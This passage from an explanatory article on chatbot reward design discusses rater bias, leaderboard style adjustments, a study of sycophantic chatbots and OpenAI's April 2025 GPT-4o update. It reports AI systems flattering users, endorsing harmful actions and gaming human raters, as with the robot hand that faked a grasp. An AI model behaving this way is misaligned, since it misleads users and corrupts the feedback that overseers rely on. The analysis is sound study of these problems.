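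The next table keeps the 80% vote for courtesy and changes only the vote between the rude correct answer and the polite wrong one, under the assumption that courtesy is worth the same in right and wrong answers.

| Raters who prefer the rude truth | Value of correctness | Penalty for rudeness, with correctness worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.33 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 2.23 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 1.00 |
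| 40% | 0.98 | 1.41 |

The same penalty can therefore more than quadruple depending on who votes. Raters who don't know whether 91 is prime have little besides tone to judge by, so their votes shift the result toward the lower rows.

The instructions given to raters also affect their votes. The same raters may vote 95% one way when told to "reject any answer with a false claim" and only 60% that way when told to "choose the answer you would rather receive". When Mu and colleagues gave raters loose instructions, the raters relied on their own preferences.

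The choice of pairs can leave the relative weight of correctness and courtesy undetermined. Suppose every pair sets a polite correct answer against a rude wrong one, and 95% of raters choose the first. Correctness and courtesy are then worth 2.94 points together, but the votes don't show how to divide those points between them. A reward model that gives all 2.94 points to courtesy fits the votes perfectly. A network might well learn something close to that, since courteous phrases are easier to detect than false arithmetic. Only pairs in which the two qualities conflict, or in which just one of them differs, can show how to divide the points.

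### What better practice can and can't fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulties with this approach. It separates those that better practice could fix from those that would remain as long as human approval supplied the reward.

Choosing the raters is one of the fixable problems. OpenAI reported that about half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were between 25 and 34, and it selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of instructions changed the results. Raters also make careless mistakes, especially when paid per comparison.

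Raters sometimes see too little to judge well. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. A rater who sees only a chatbot's last reply, without the rest of the conversation or a source for its claims, has a similar problem.

Casper and colleagues considered several difficulties fundamental, and two of these concern the raters' judgment. Some work is too hard for people to judge reliably, even with time and full information. In a study of model-written summaries, raters with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors. People can also be wrong in predictable ways, such as by trusting a confident tone, and training on their approval then favors whatever misleads them. Casper and colleagues still credited the method with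 advantages over hand-written proxies, since it lets people convey goals they can't formalize and can reduce reward hacking. They also thought it unclear how much of chatbots' sycophancy came from this training, because models showed some before it.

### Votes for length, layout and cheerfulness

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, offers a large record of what people vote for. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a score for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the leaderboard's researchers separated style from the rest. They added style terms to the fit:

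P(A over B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and γ measures how strongly the style feature sways votes. For length, they started from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a small one (0.02). They then put this measure on a common scale with three others, which counted lists, headings and bold passages.

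Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One extra unit on the length measure raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%, while one extra unit of headings barely raises it. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so people seemed to prefer lists partly because answers with lists tended to be longer.

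The adjustment moved some models a long way. The table shows ranks before and after it, with ties allowed.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

These results are observational, as LMSYS acknowledges. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so the adjustment may remove some credit that long answers deserve.

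Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives similar results from the company's own chat platform. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of thought. No designer would write a reward for slow loading, and a reward model isn't given the loading time, but it can learn to favor features of the text that slow answers share.

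In 2025 the leaderboard, now called Arena, extended the adjustment to emoji and tone. A language model sorted the chatbots' replies into five tones. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost even to very negative ones, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. After the adjustment for tone and style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customized that Llama version "to optimize for human preference," according to a statement from the leaderboard quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The model's drop in rank suggests that some of the optimization went into tone, although cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways.

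Some of voters' preferences have nothing to do with the answer. A May 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that, in a new batch of votes, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model they had just been talking to. Arena corrected for both by adding more terms to the fit.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that these judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

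A designer can use the leaderboard's method by including terms for length and layout when fitting a reward model, then leaving those terms out when scoring answers for training. This works for features the designer wants to ignore, but the designer wants to keep some of the effect of courtesy and has to choose its weight by hand.

### Votes for agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in *Science*, examined a preference that is harder to adjust for. They first measured how often 11 chatbots sided with users, computing

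endorsement rate = (replies that affirm the user's action) / (replies that clearly affirm or reject it).

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, chatbots affirmed the user's action 48 percentage points more often than people did, who affirmed it 39% of the time. On 2,000 Reddit posts chosen because readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the chatbots affirmed the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they affirmed the action 47% of the time.

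The study's headline figure is that chatbots affirmed users 49% more often than people did. Cheng and colleagues don't show the calculation, but 49 is the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47. If they calculated it that way, the figure is a difference in percentage points. It also depends on the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero because of how the posts were selected.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how users respond:

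- 804 participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had found them at fault. They read a reply that either sided with them or did not, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one.
- 801 participants read the neutral versions, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply.
- 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either sided with them or did not.

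In all three experiments, participants rated the replies that sided with them as roughly 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return. But these replies also strengthened their belief that they were right in the conflict, by 25% to 62%, and reduced their willingness to apologize or make amends by 10% to 28%.

In the first experiment, a warm tone had no significant effect on participants' ratings of quality or on how right they felt. They gave higher ratings to replies that agreed with them, whether the tone was warm or neutral. Adjusting for length, layout or cheerfulness would therefore leave this preference in place, and a reward model could learn to score "You're right, 91 is prime" above a polite correction. Ibrahim and colleagues gave such ratings as one possible reason warmer models make more mistakes.

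The experiments differ from the training of a reward model in that each participant judged a single reply or conversation, so the ratings don't show what share of participants would choose the agreeable reply if they saw it beside a critical one. The study also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the agreement there may have been deserved.

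### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Such preferences can harm a product, as OpenAI learned when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model, fully rolled out on April 25, 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

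OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account followed on May 2. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together, the company believes, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (The first account presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an established part of training, while the second describes an additional signal. OpenAI may have used the data in another way before.)

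Adding a reward signal can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing one is unchanged. Suppose a user insists that 91 is prime, and the existing reward scores a polite correction 1 point above agreement. Three changes each cut that lead by 0.4 points. If the designer tests them one at a time, the correction still leads by 0.6 in each test. With all three in place, agreement leads by 0.2, and training starts to favor it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but they are consistent with its report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

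OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it had the same weakness as the new reward signal. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they weren't checking for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers, launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

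OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial that users could opt into. Most of these changes concern testing, but OpenAI also said the reward would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure than a click. The case is good evidence that the company's tests had a gap, but weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not shown an experiment that isolates the thumbs signal.

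### Rules for facts, comparisons for tone

A written rule is better where a program can check the claim. A program that multiplies 7 by 13 gets the same result every time, whereas 30% of the raters in the opening example voted for the wrong answer. Rules also suit rare, serious mistakes. If 95% of raters reject a dangerous dose and 95% reject an insult, the learned reward gap is the same for both, and only a designer can decide that the dose matters a hundred times as much.

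Mu and colleagues pointed out that rules are also easier to change than comparisons. If a company decides that its chatbot should stop recommending a particular helpline, thousands of old comparisons may still favor replies that mention it, and the company has to replace them or add enough new ones to outweigh them.

Comparisons are better for tone, because raters can judge a whole conversation without splitting courtesy into yes-or-no items. Christiano and colleagues found a similar advantage with a simulated robot. Its standard reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the judgments of people who looked for an upright posture when comparing clips.

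The designer can keep agreement and error from affecting votes on tone by pairing answers that make the same claims. "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13" and "No, 7 times 13, as anyone could check" both contradict a user who thinks 91 is prime, so a rater can't favor either for agreeing with the user. If 80% of raters choose the first, the learned gap between the two scores is 1.39. A designer who wants rudeness to lower the total score by 0.05 of the value of a correct answer multiplies the learned score by 0.05/1.39, or 0.036, and adds it to the fact checker's score. The training pairs never set a true answer against a false one, so the reward model's scores for false answers may vary for accidental reasons. A gate, or a cap on the style score, limits how much this variation affects the total.

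Developers already combine hand-written rules with learned reward models, as DeepSeek did for R1 and Mu and colleagues did with rule-based rewards. OpenAI describes a broader mixture for ChatGPT, with signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published principles, and liked by users. It says that the choice of signals and their relative weights affect how the model behaves, and that the right set is hard to find.

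Each new signal changes the exchange rates among the others, so the designer has to measure them again after every addition. For the chatbot, that means rescoring a fixed list of pairs in which a mistaken user receives either a courteous correction or friendly agreement. The designer should score the pairs with the combined reward, including all planned changes, and check how far the correction leads as well as whether it leads. If the lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.2, the correction still scores higher, but one more change could reverse the order.
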